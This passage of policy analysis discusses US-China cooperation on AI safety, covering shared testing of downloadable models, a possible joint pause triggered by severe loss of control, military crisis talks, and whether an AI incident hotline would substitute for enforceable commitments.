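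The two countries could also compare testing methods on models that anyone can download. American officials can already download and test many leading Chinese models without permission, but the best American models are closed. Comparing methods would reveal few secrets, but it would not give China access to the models it probably worries about most.

Such modest steps can prepare for larger ones. Agreeing on what counts as a severe loss of control, for example, would give the two governments part of the trigger for a joint pause clause. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Military officials have begun to do so, with meetings in Washington on crisis communication and in Shanghai in November on unsafe encounters at sea. Yet their planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved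 slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

A hotline can also become a substitute for stronger commitments. It lets both presidents announce progress on AI safety without slowing any training runs, and it requires no inspections, so even after a decade of prompt notices neither side could check the other's data centres. At present substitution seems more likely, since neither government has tied the channel to any later step. They could change that by agreeing now that a certain kind of incident will oblige them to negotiate about its cause or let each other's experts examine the logs. A government would also show that it takes the channel seriously if it reported an embarrassing incident that the other side had not discovered, but neither is known to have done so.
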